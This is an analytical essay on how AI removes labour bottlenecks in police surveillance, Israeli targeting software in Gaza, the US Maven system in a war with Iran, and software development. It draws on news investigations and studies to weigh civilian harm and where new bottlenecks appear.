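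The saving may matter more for single cases than for constant surveillance. Suppose a detective wants to check 200 cameras for the three hours around a crime. Watching the footage would take a person 600 hours and cost $15,000, which a police department might spend on a murder. With AI at 9 cents an hour, the same search would cost $54, a reasonable amount for a stolen bicycle. The department could search much more often without new legal powers or more cameras.

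Constant watching would soon create another bottleneck, because somebody has to check the alerts. If the model raised one false alert in every 100 hours of video, Chicago's cameras would produce about 7,700 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 80 people working eight-hour shifts. Sending an officer to look would take much longer. Some errors are hard to avoid. According to the law review article, software can confuse a fight with a hug, and police have made several false arrests after facial recognition identified the wrong person. Reviewers who spent less time on each alert would miss more of these mistakes.

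Messages would cost even less to analyze. If a million people each sent 40 messages a day, with 50 tokens in each, a model could read all 40 million for about $200 a day at the same price. People who needed ten seconds per message would take 111,000 hours. A government that already had the messages would no longer have to choose whose to read. To get messages from a company, police would still usually need a legal order, and the company can't hand over readable copies of encrypted messages if it doesn't hold the keys.

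Courts have not settled how the Fourth Amendment applies to AI that searches public video. The law review article argues that the software conducts a search each time it matches an object with stored data, unlike an officer who merely looks at a screen. Opponents can cite the 1983 beeper case and Scalia's statement in *Jones* that merely watching someone has never counted as a search, even if it would take a large team. The article's argument seems stronger when police reconstruct weeks of somebody's movements, which is close to what the Court restricted in *Carpenter*, than when software spots a gun on one camera.

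### Whether people behave differently when watched

Sotomayor wrote in *Jones* that knowing the government may be watching "chills associational and expressive freedoms". Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful conduct because someone may be watching or recording them. They might skip a protest, or put off visiting a clinic or a mosque. If the effect is large, cheap surveillance harms many people the police never investigate.

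The claim is plausible, but Sotomayor supported it with a legal argument rather than a measurement. EFF asserts that license plate searches undeniably chill animal rights activists, but the group it discusses, Direct Action Everywhere, told EFF only that it wasn't surprised by the scrutiny. EFF also advises protesters to consider walking, cycling or parking farther away. People who follow that advice change their behavior but still attend.

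Turnout at the 2025 protests doesn't settle the question either. By some estimates, the "No Kings" marches that October were among the largest in American history, even though police were searching license plate records at the time. But many marchers probably didn't know about the searches, which EFF described only afterward, and nobody can count the people who stayed home. A better study would track attendance at similar events or clinics before and after local people learned about the cameras.

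The effect presumably depends more on what people believe about surveillance than on how much of it there is. Secret tracking can't deter people until they hear of it, and a camera that nobody monitors may still deter people who think somebody is watching. AI could make that belief true more often. Police hope for the same reaction when they say cameras prevent crime, so anyone who expects cameras to deter thieves should also expect them to deter some protesters.

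## Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel has watched the Gaza Strip for decades with drones, satellites and phone taps, and it collected more information than its staff could study. Before the air force can use a recorded phone call to choose a target, someone has to work out who was speaking, what that person does and where they are. In several wars the air force ran out of known targets before the fighting ended, so the military built software to find more. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, the military struck 15,000 targets by its own count, more than twice as many as in any earlier Gaza campaign.

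The war began after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages on October 7. Within hours, Israeli commanders loosened the rules on whom officers could strike and how many civilians they could put at risk. Both the software and the new rules could have raised the number of strikes. Much of the evidence comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel.

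### Why the air force ran out of targets

The Israeli military keeps a target bank, a list of places and people it is ready to strike. According to The Washington Post, each entry gave precise coordinates, down to a particular tunnel or the floor of an apartment building. Analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep its entry up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it. Building such a bank took years.

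Intelligence officers quoted in +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023) said that, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force ran out of targets of military value in Gaza after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, the military announced a targeting directorate in 2019, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to build up a list of targets before a war started.

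Yossi Sariel, who took command of the signals intelligence division Unit 8200 in 2021, wrote in a book that human beings were "the bottleneck" in creating and approving targets, according to Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*. He imagined 80,000 targets prepared before a war and 1,500 new ones on each day of fighting. By October 2023, one of The Washington Post's sources said, 60 percent of the unit's employees worked in engineering and technology, twice as many as a decade earlier, and the unit had cut its Arabic specialists.

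### What the Gospel and Lavender do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes structures to attack. They include tunnels, rocket sites, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are high-rises and public buildings. According to +972's sources, the military strikes power targets partly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The software combines intercepted calls, satellite images and other data. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer told The Washington Post that the algorithm cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vetted the Gospel's recommendations, and a senior officer added the accepted ones to the target bank.

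Lavender is software that rates people, and Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that a Unit 8200 officer described either Lavender or a closely related tool in a February 2023 presentation. The software learns what the records of known militants have in common, then looks for similar records among people nobody has labeled as militants or civilians. Being in a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses can raise a person's score. Officers choose the score above which someone can become a target.

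Such a search easily produces false positives, because few people in Gaza are militants. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members among 2.3 million residents. A tool that wrongly flagged just 1 percent of everyone else would misidentify about 22,700 people, about three-quarters of the estimated number of Hamas members.

A third tool, Where's Daddy?, tracks the phones of people marked as targets and alerts officers when a target reaches a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has such a tool, but not how it works. The group considers phone locations too imprecise to use for attacks, partly because people in a war often change phones.

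Analysts still had to check identities, estimate how many civilians were nearby and plan the strike. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 interviews with soldiers and officials, describes one common method of checking. Software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. If the two roughly matched, it recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to find out whether they had located a militant.

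### Kochavi's 100 targets a day

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, gave the best-known figures in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* (2023). He said the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, but that in the May 2021 campaign a new system produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them.

At 100 targets a day, the system produced at most about 1,100 during the 11-day campaign. The same rate over a year would yield 36,500, or 730 times the old annual number, but nobody could expect it to hold in quiet months. During a war, analysts have more to find because fighters launch rockets, move weapons and call one another, and the staff work around the clock.

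The old figure of 50 targets a year is also a doubtful baseline. At that rate, analysts would have added about 100 targets between the 2012 and 2014 campaigns, but the military struck more than 5,000 in 2014. Kochavi may have counted only the most thoroughly researched targets, or the military may always have found most of its targets during the fighting.

He had reported a much smaller gain in November 2022, while still in office. The military could then produce a year's worth of targets in "a month or two", depending on the region, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did’*. That is 6 to 12 times the previous rate, and probably a better guide to the directorate's ordinary output.

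If the military attacked half of the 1,100 targets, AI supplied at most 550 of the 1,500 it struck in 2021. This is consistent with a Washington Post report that a Unit 8200 commander said in a talk that data science had helped hit 450. A senior official said in 2023 that the military could now generate targets faster than it attacked them. But the air force had reportedly run out of worthwhile targets by the tenth day of the 2021 campaign, so many of the targets it did not attack may have had little value.

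The figures from 2023 are also hard to interpret. According to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, the directorate began the war with several thousand targets in Gaza and produced about 150 a day. At that rate, it would have produced roughly 4,000 in the first four weeks, a third of the 12,000 targets the military had struck by then. The rest presumably came from the prewar bank and from other units. Yet the military announced on November 2 that the Gospel had helped it bomb all 12,000. Perhaps it counted every target that had passed through the system, including targets that people had found.

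### The 37,000 names and the 20-second check

Abraham (2024) interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. Four said that the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their accounts. The figure is the peak number of people marked, which depended on the score chosen as the cutoff, and not the number of strikes.

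According to the officers, Lavender was only an aid at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers act on its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 wrong names out of 37,000. The true number could be higher, because lowering the required score adds people who look less like known militants, and a check of earlier names wouldn't reveal errors among them. The officers said Lavender had flagged police, civil defense workers, militants' relatives and people using a militant's old phone.

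The claim about 20-second reviews comes from one officer, who said that was the usual time spent on each target before authorizing a strike, just to make sure the person was male. The Washington Post reported that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. Its sources said that at the start of the war the military cut the number of pieces of human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one, and that some soldiers attacked people with none. Some of the officers who spoke to Kingsley confirmed a target only after hearing the person talk about serving in Hamas's military wing. Three said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough.

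Twenty-second reviews were therefore not typical across the whole military. Some units probably did barely check targets, since three news organizations reported it, although they may have interviewed some of the same people. It is not known how many strikes followed such checks.

Two of the officers Abraham interviewed defended the practice. One said there was no time in a war to investigate every junior militant. The other trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This worry about human judgment is reasonable, but nobody has published an error rate for analysts in that state to compare with Lavender's. The Washington Post reported that an internal audit found one language tool less accurate than a human officer.

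Software also replaced some of the work of counting civilians. According to Kingsley, the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers then usually assumed that the same share had left the building they meant to strike. A more careful check, tracing the phones of the building's prewar residents, could take over an hour.

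On November 16, 2023, the military struck a three-story house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The neighborhood was largely empty, so the method would have produced an estimate of only a few people inside. But relatives had moved in, and the house held 52 people. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead.

### The military's reply

In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. The IDF also denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said analysts must examine each target independently and commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike. It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

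Some of the evidence supports this account. The soldiers and officials who described Lavender to Kingsley also called it a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. But the denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, in which the officer described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". A rule requiring an independent examination also doesn't show that every unit followed it.

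The military told The Washington Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. That could be true of a single strike if better data led officers to choose a smaller bomb or wait until a family had left. Total harm could still rise if officers approved many more strikes or accepted more deaths in each.

### Looser rules or faster analysis

The rules for strikes changed first. According to Kingsley, an order issued at 1 p.m. on October 7 let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians. Sometimes they could risk five civilian deaths, but rarely ten or more. Most of Kingsley's sources were anonymous, but the reporters verified the orders with officers who knew their content, so the limit of 20 is better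 documented than the 20-second review.

On October 8 the high command also limited the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger in a day to 500. Twenty-five strikes at the new maximum of 20 civilians each would reach that limit. The high command removed the limit two days later, more than a week before the general permission to rely on Lavender.

Figures that +972 Magazine collected for five campaigns also suggest that AI alone didn't cause the increase.

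| Campaign | Length | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 days | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 days | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 days | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 days | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to November 10 | 35 days | 15,000 | 429 |

The military already had its target-finding software in 2021 but struck fewer targets a day than in 2008 or 2012. In August 2022 it struck 200 Islamic Jihad targets in 55 hours, or about 87 a day, which Kochavi credited largely to the AI-supported directorate, according to All Israel News. The number of targets struck per day therefore didn't rise when the military used AI under the older rules. But these campaigns were limited, and the government may not have wanted more strikes.

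In 2023 the military struck targets fastest at the beginning, hitting 2,687 in the first five days, or 537 a day, and then averaging about 410 a day until November 10. Nearly half of the early targets, 1,329, were power targets, compared with nine in the whole 2021 campaign. Choosing them may have taken little analysis. A former intelligence official told +972 that Hamas had something in every building, so anyone who wanted to could turn a high-rise into a target. But the directorate had spent four years adding to the target bank with help from AI, so the software may have contributed even in those first days.

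The later decline in munitions use also suggests that the software didn't determine how heavily Israel bombed. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 but fewer than 2,500 a month from February through May 2024, Kingsley reported. The military presumably still had the software. By late January, officers needed special permission for most strikes on low-ranking militants that would endanger more than ten civilians. But the military was also saving ammunition and had already destroyed many of its targets, so the stricter rules explain only part of the drop.

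The best evidence that the software mattered comes from when the prewar target list ran low. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of the list within days. Two people told The Washington Post that the Gospel quickly produced hundreds more targets, which let the bombing continue without a break.

The software mattered even more for finding junior militants. An officer told Abraham that Israel hadn't routinely tracked them before the war and didn't know who they were. Intelligence staff could investigate and locate a few dozen senior commanders by hand. An order to strike every fighter would have had much less effect without a quick way to list tens of thousands of people.

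Abraham's sources said the decision to target all ranks came first and created the need for automation. Some people familiar with the military instead told The Washington Post that automation had made the looser limits on civilian deaths possible. Both accounts could be true. The Washington Post dates Lavender to 2020, and Sariel had publicly proposed target lists of this size before the war, so commanders may have written the October 7 order knowing they could fill such lists. Records of their discussions that day might show whether they considered this.

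Lavender also made it easy to loosen the standard of proof further. An officer told Abraham that on days with too few targets, superiors shouted for more and the unit attacked people with lower scores. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* quotes an account of another officer adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. A broader definition of a militant meant more work for analysts when they built each file by hand, but with Lavender they only had to change a number.

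These added targets were marginal, and the military treated them that way. One officer called them "garbage targets". Another said the army preferred unguided bombs for junior militants because guided ones were scarce and too expensive to waste on unimportant people. Civilians suffered much of the harm from these cheaper bombs. Two officers told Kingsley that by November the air force was running short of the kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, so munitions were becoming the next bottleneck.

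Outside researchers have moved toward accepting that AI had a large role. In its first paper, RUSI doubted that the Gospel could create finished targets and thought people more likely did so from patterns the software found. After the reports on Lavender, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that Israel had used AI to expand and speed up targeting rather than refine it, but still blamed any failures on human choices. A later legal article from the Lieber Institute at West Point also describes Israel as using AI to compile potential targets.

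Most likely, the new rules caused the initial jump, and software then helped the military keep up a pace it couldn't have sustained by hand. Nobody outside the military can say how many strikes depended on each, since that would require records of the rule and intelligence behind every strike. A former official told The Washington Post that analysts could look up whether a recommendation had come from a person or an algorithm, but the reports that reached senior commanders left that out.

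## The US military's Maven system and the 2026 war with Iran

The US military has its own targeting software, the Maven Smart System, which helps officers find targets, choose weapons and order strikes. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That morning, missiles also hit a school in the city of Minab and killed more than 100 children.

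Much of the public evidence about Maven comes from officials who support it and from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026.

### From drone video to a single screen

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have AI search drone video for people and vehicles, because its drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more than analysts could watch. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment of five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Satellites made the problem worse. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar's satellites alone would take about 31,000 analysts.

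Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson describes the early software's first use in Somalia. It examined each video frame separately and recognized an object in some frames but not others, so its labels flickered. It also marked far too many things. Analysts found it distracting and soon stopped using it. The project sent someone to work alongside them and adjust the software, which eventually spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

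Finding objects was only part of the work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, estimated that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software did all the gathering, the same people could do about 33 times as much analysis. The estimate is rough and comes from the project's founder, but it helps explain why the Pentagon later built a system to gather the data.

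An officer using the Maven Smart System sees a map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the system drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Image recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst checks the label. Once the officer selects a target, the system compares available nearby weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. A Pentagon official quoted by CSIS said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection between them.

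Palantir later added language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, although Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over limits on its use. Officers can ask these models questions in ordinary language and have them look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets.

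### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system in 2020. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by 2022 it let 20 people do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. CSIS dates the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024. It quotes an assessment that the corps matched the 2003 targeting cell's performance on time-critical targets, which a military must strike quickly before they move or do harm. Many experts consider that cell, which had more than 2,000 staff, the most efficient in American history.

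The comparison is between an exercise and a war. The staff in 2003 had a real enemy trying to deceive them, and people would die if they made a mistake. The 20 people in the later cell presumably don't include the engineers who maintained the software or the workers who prepared its training data. Computer networks also improved a great deal in those 20 years, so AI doesn't explain the whole difference. Even so, the exercise makes a tenfold saving believable, and that would still be very large.

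Army officials mostly quote figures about handling more targets, although the saving in labor would also have let the Army move most of its targeting staff to other work.

### Targets processed and targets struck

GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that the corps's targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation. Officials told GAO they believed this could grow to 5,000 a day with advanced AI. GAO doesn't report how many of the 55 were struck. It mentions that members of the corps went to Germany for nine months in 2022 to support NATO. If that was the operation, American forces presumably struck none of the targets, because the United States wasn't fighting Russia.

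Manson gives the same upper limit. According to GZERO Media (2026), she said that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, and 5,000 with them. The Verge, describing her book, reports an official's claim that the United States had gone from "hitting" under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and then up to 5,000. The highest figure more plausibly counts targets processed than targets hit, because the US military has not reported anywhere near 5,000 strikes in a day.

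Three other claims of a tenfold gain may not be independent evidence, because they may all come from the same internal estimate. Central Command told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting new data-sharing tools. An official told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster, and that language models added a further fivefold gain. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran as ten times what was possible before Maven, but it doesn't name an earlier campaign for comparison.

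| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 55 a day | Targets that one Army team processed |
| 5,000 a day, in GAO's report | Targets that officials thought the team could process in future |
| Tenfold rise at Central Command | Targets it could identify and act on |
| Under 100, then 1,000, then 5,000 a day | Probably targets processed, though The Verge says hit |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck in Iran |
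| 13,000 in a month | Targets struck in Iran |

Processing 5,000 targets a day would leave little time for human review. A team of 20 people working eight hours a day would have almost three hours of staff time per target at 55 targets a day, but less than two minutes at 5,000. Manson describes an Army targeter who started as a skeptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

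The Army also wants its units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, according to Breaking Defense (2025). That goal counts decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. The share of targets that officers dismiss would help show how carefully they review the software's proposals, but the military doesn't seem to publish it.

### The first month of the war

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reports that the number of targets struck reached 13,000 after a month. O'Connor describes a joint campaign with Israel, but the figure probably covers only American strikes, because Manson attributes a similar total to Central Command.

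After the first day, the military's pace fell to an average of a little over 400 targets a day. The average for the whole month was about 430, almost the same as Israel's 429 a day during the first 35 days in Gaza. No earlier day on record in Gaza or Somalia came close to the first day in Iran. Israel averaged 537 targets a day in its first five days of war in 2023. In Somalia, a much smaller conflict, *Back Again* (2023) counted 329 likely American airstrikes in all, about a third of the number of targets struck in Iran in 24 hours.

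Planners had probably prepared most of the first day's targets in advance, since military bases rarely move and the United States chose when to attack. Maven may have shortened that preparation. But the number of aircraft and missiles in the region also limited the first day's strikes, and President Trump decided to begin with a massive attack. Manson told Hendrix that the totals aren't necessarily due to AI, although Central Command credits AI with cutting some steps from hours or days to seconds.

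If the system could process 5,000 targets a day, staff could have handled the month's 13,000 in less than three days. Target processing therefore probably did not limit strikes for most of the month.

The rules for using force had also changed, as they had in Israel. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration let lower-ranking commanders authorize lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Both changes would have allowed more strikes even with the old software, and no published record separates their effect from Maven's.

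### The strike on the Minab school

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

A preliminary military inquiry had found by March 11 that American forces hit the school because of a "targeting error", according to Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*. The Pentagon still hadn't published its findings in late November, so most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials.

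The reports agree that the intelligence was out of date. In CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), sources said the military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to the New York Times, the record may have gone uncorrected because the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically treated Iran's navy as a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. If so, the mistake came partly from a labor bottleneck that Maven hadn't removed, since people still have to update the records that software can retrieve in seconds.

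The software also seems to have given a warning. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts for staff to recheck old intelligence, and three sources told CNN that people ignored repeated warnings about the site for "expediency".

*Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. The headline mentions only the AI system, which goes further than these findings. In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the activist newsletter writer Erfan (2026) traces the findings to a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the review, and adds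 that the military relied on AI for work that used to take analysts hours.

The staff cuts were part of a larger change. In 2025 the administration ended a 2022 program that called for real-time maps of where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. A current map of civilians would have been especially useful at Minab, where the target was a school that the military had recorded as a naval base.

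Militaries made such mistakes before they had AI. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and an American airstrike hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. AI most likely contributed to the Minab strike by making it easy to approve a long list without checking each entry. If checking one target took an hour, checking 1,000 would take 125 people a full working day. A day's delay would be serious once a war had begun, but the United States could have checked the targets in the weeks before it attacked.

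The military was also slow to investigate. CNN reported in July that leaders hadn't ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. An official told CNN that the investigation had taken longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that unless a military assesses the results of operations involving AI, it can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

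### Running out of targets and ammunition

In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that his forces had struck most of the designated targets in Iran, according to O'Connor, who cites Axios's sources. By mid-July, Central Command was reporting strikes on "dozens" of sites in a night, according to a Stars and Stripes post. The government may also have wanted a more limited campaign by then, so a shortage of targets may not fully explain the decline.

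American officials had made similar remarks during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan, and Israel had the same problem in Gaza. Faster targeting makes the problem arise sooner. The first month's strikes partly cleared a backlog of sites the United States already considered worth attacking. Once it had hit most of them, it could slow down, bomb some again or accept less valuable targets. There is no public account of how much it did each, or of whether it lowered its standard of proof, as some Israeli units did when their lists ran low.

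The war has not ended in an American victory. In late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war had surprised them. His criticism seems fair when applied to the public claims, since a count of targets struck measures the military's activity rather than its effect on Iran. But it doesn't show that a slower campaign would have worked better. The United States also failed to win in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite far greater firepower, so AI probably made it easier to repeat an old mistake.

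Ammunition is another limit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units with faster targeting will run out of ammunition quickly unless the Army also speeds up resupply. They suggest using AI to plan deliveries, but much of the information it would need is in slides and spreadsheets kept by individual units. Even perfect planning would only get existing shells to the guns sooner, and the Army would still need factories to make more.

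Air strikes have a different bottleneck, the planning of each day's flights, which usually takes 72 hours because staff have to match targets with weapons, aircraft and crews. That delay matters little for a fixed base, but a missile launcher can drive away long before the aircraft arrive. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could greatly shorten the process. If it does, commanders could strike more mobile targets, and the supply of bombs and crews would become more important.

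### Civilian harm after Maven reached Somalia

Supporters of Maven say it can make strikes more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked for such an improvement in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's AI in December 2017. The United States had already been carrying out strikes and raids there for more than ten years, so Shabibi could compare civilian harm before and after the AI was introduced. He found that harm had increased, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

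The comparison depends on Airwars' record of strikes. *Back Again* explains that the group compiles it from American and Somali news, military statements, Somali posts on Twitter, work by organizations such as Amnesty International, and official replies to information requests. The record therefore includes strikes that the military doesn't announce. The military had claimed only 245 of the 329 likely strikes in *Back Again*.

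Deaths are harder to count. Airwars estimated in 2020 that American forces had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the military acknowledged two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that the military denied killing any civilians in more than 100 strikes since 2017. Amnesty investigated five strikes from 2017 and 2018 and concluded that they had killed 14 civilians.

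Comparing totals can't show that Maven caused the increase, because the military keeps secret how many strikes used it, and analysts stopped using the first version soon after it arrived. Looser rules on strikes are a more likely explanation for much of the increase. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017, nine months before Maven reached the country, which lifted restrictions on strikes there.

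The study is more useful for checking the claim that AI protects civilians. If Maven had greatly reduced the danger to them, one might expect some sign of it in the record, though a large increase in strikes could hide a modest improvement. A stronger test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but only the military has the records to do that.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria where the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed and that the ground commander might otherwise never have known about. The commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

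### The military's case for speed

The military's argument begins with the many American troops killed by roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Cukor was frustrated that intelligence officers couldn't easily search old records for information about the bombs. Manson says the United States had enormous firepower but couldn't always put it in the right place. Software that finds an ambush before soldiers reach it could save their lives, as the case of the person in the bushes in Somalia suggests.

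Supporters also point out that people make poor decisions when they are tired or overwhelmed. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. AI can process more data than a crew can and doesn't need sleep. NGA runs Maven's image recognition, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes progress toward matching or exceeding human accuracy in detecting and tracking objects. CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without making analysis less rigorous.

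Better detection would help civilians most when it shows that they are near a target. But correctly recognizing a vehicle doesn't reveal who is inside or whether they are dangerous, which was the deciding question in Barakat's case. Cooper insists that people will always decide what to shoot, but that protects no one unless those people have time to question the software's proposal and current information to check it against.

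Maven could provide some of that time. If it saves an analyst two hours on a target, the analyst could spend one of them looking for signs of civilians and still finish sooner. The military could also have the software block any target whose intelligence is too old until someone has checked it, instead of only displaying a warning. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

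## Software and security flaws: more output, but the next stage stays slow

When writing code takes less work, a software company can run short of people to check it, just as an army that selects targets faster can run short of ammunition. Ordinary software work is a useful test of how much an increase in output at one stage changes the final result, because programmers don't need legal power over anyone to write more code and their tools record every stage of the work.

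### From written code to finished software

Programmers save their work in small steps called commits. When a set of changes is ready, they submit a pull request, asking colleagues to review the changes and add them to the main program. A release is a version packaged for users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured AI's effect at each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code.

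The study used public records and internal Microsoft data to find out when each developer first used three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code under the developer's supervision; and agents that complete a task alone. It matched each new user with a developer who was active on the same date a year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately. It then compared the two developers' output, each relative to their own earlier average. The main results come from weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting had passed.

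| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | About 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | About 30% |

The often-quoted 180 percent is a sum of estimates from different groups of developers, so it is less certain than its parts. But the gain also shrinks between commits and releases for supervised agents alone, with commits more than doubling and releases rising by a fifth. The release figures cover only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool, so they exclude anyone who released a first program with AI's help.

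Developers may also start using new tools just as a busy period begins. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub account had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging programs, raised them by 23 percent. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the 109 percent increase for supervised agents, but not most of it.

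Their explanation for the shrinking gain is that extra code is of little use unless people also put more effort into reviewing and assembling it. In their model, if the amount of code grows by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of that stage grows by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises when it receives 1 percent more code. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the code raises that stage's output by 21 percent, and ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing more, because the people at that stage are now the bottleneck.

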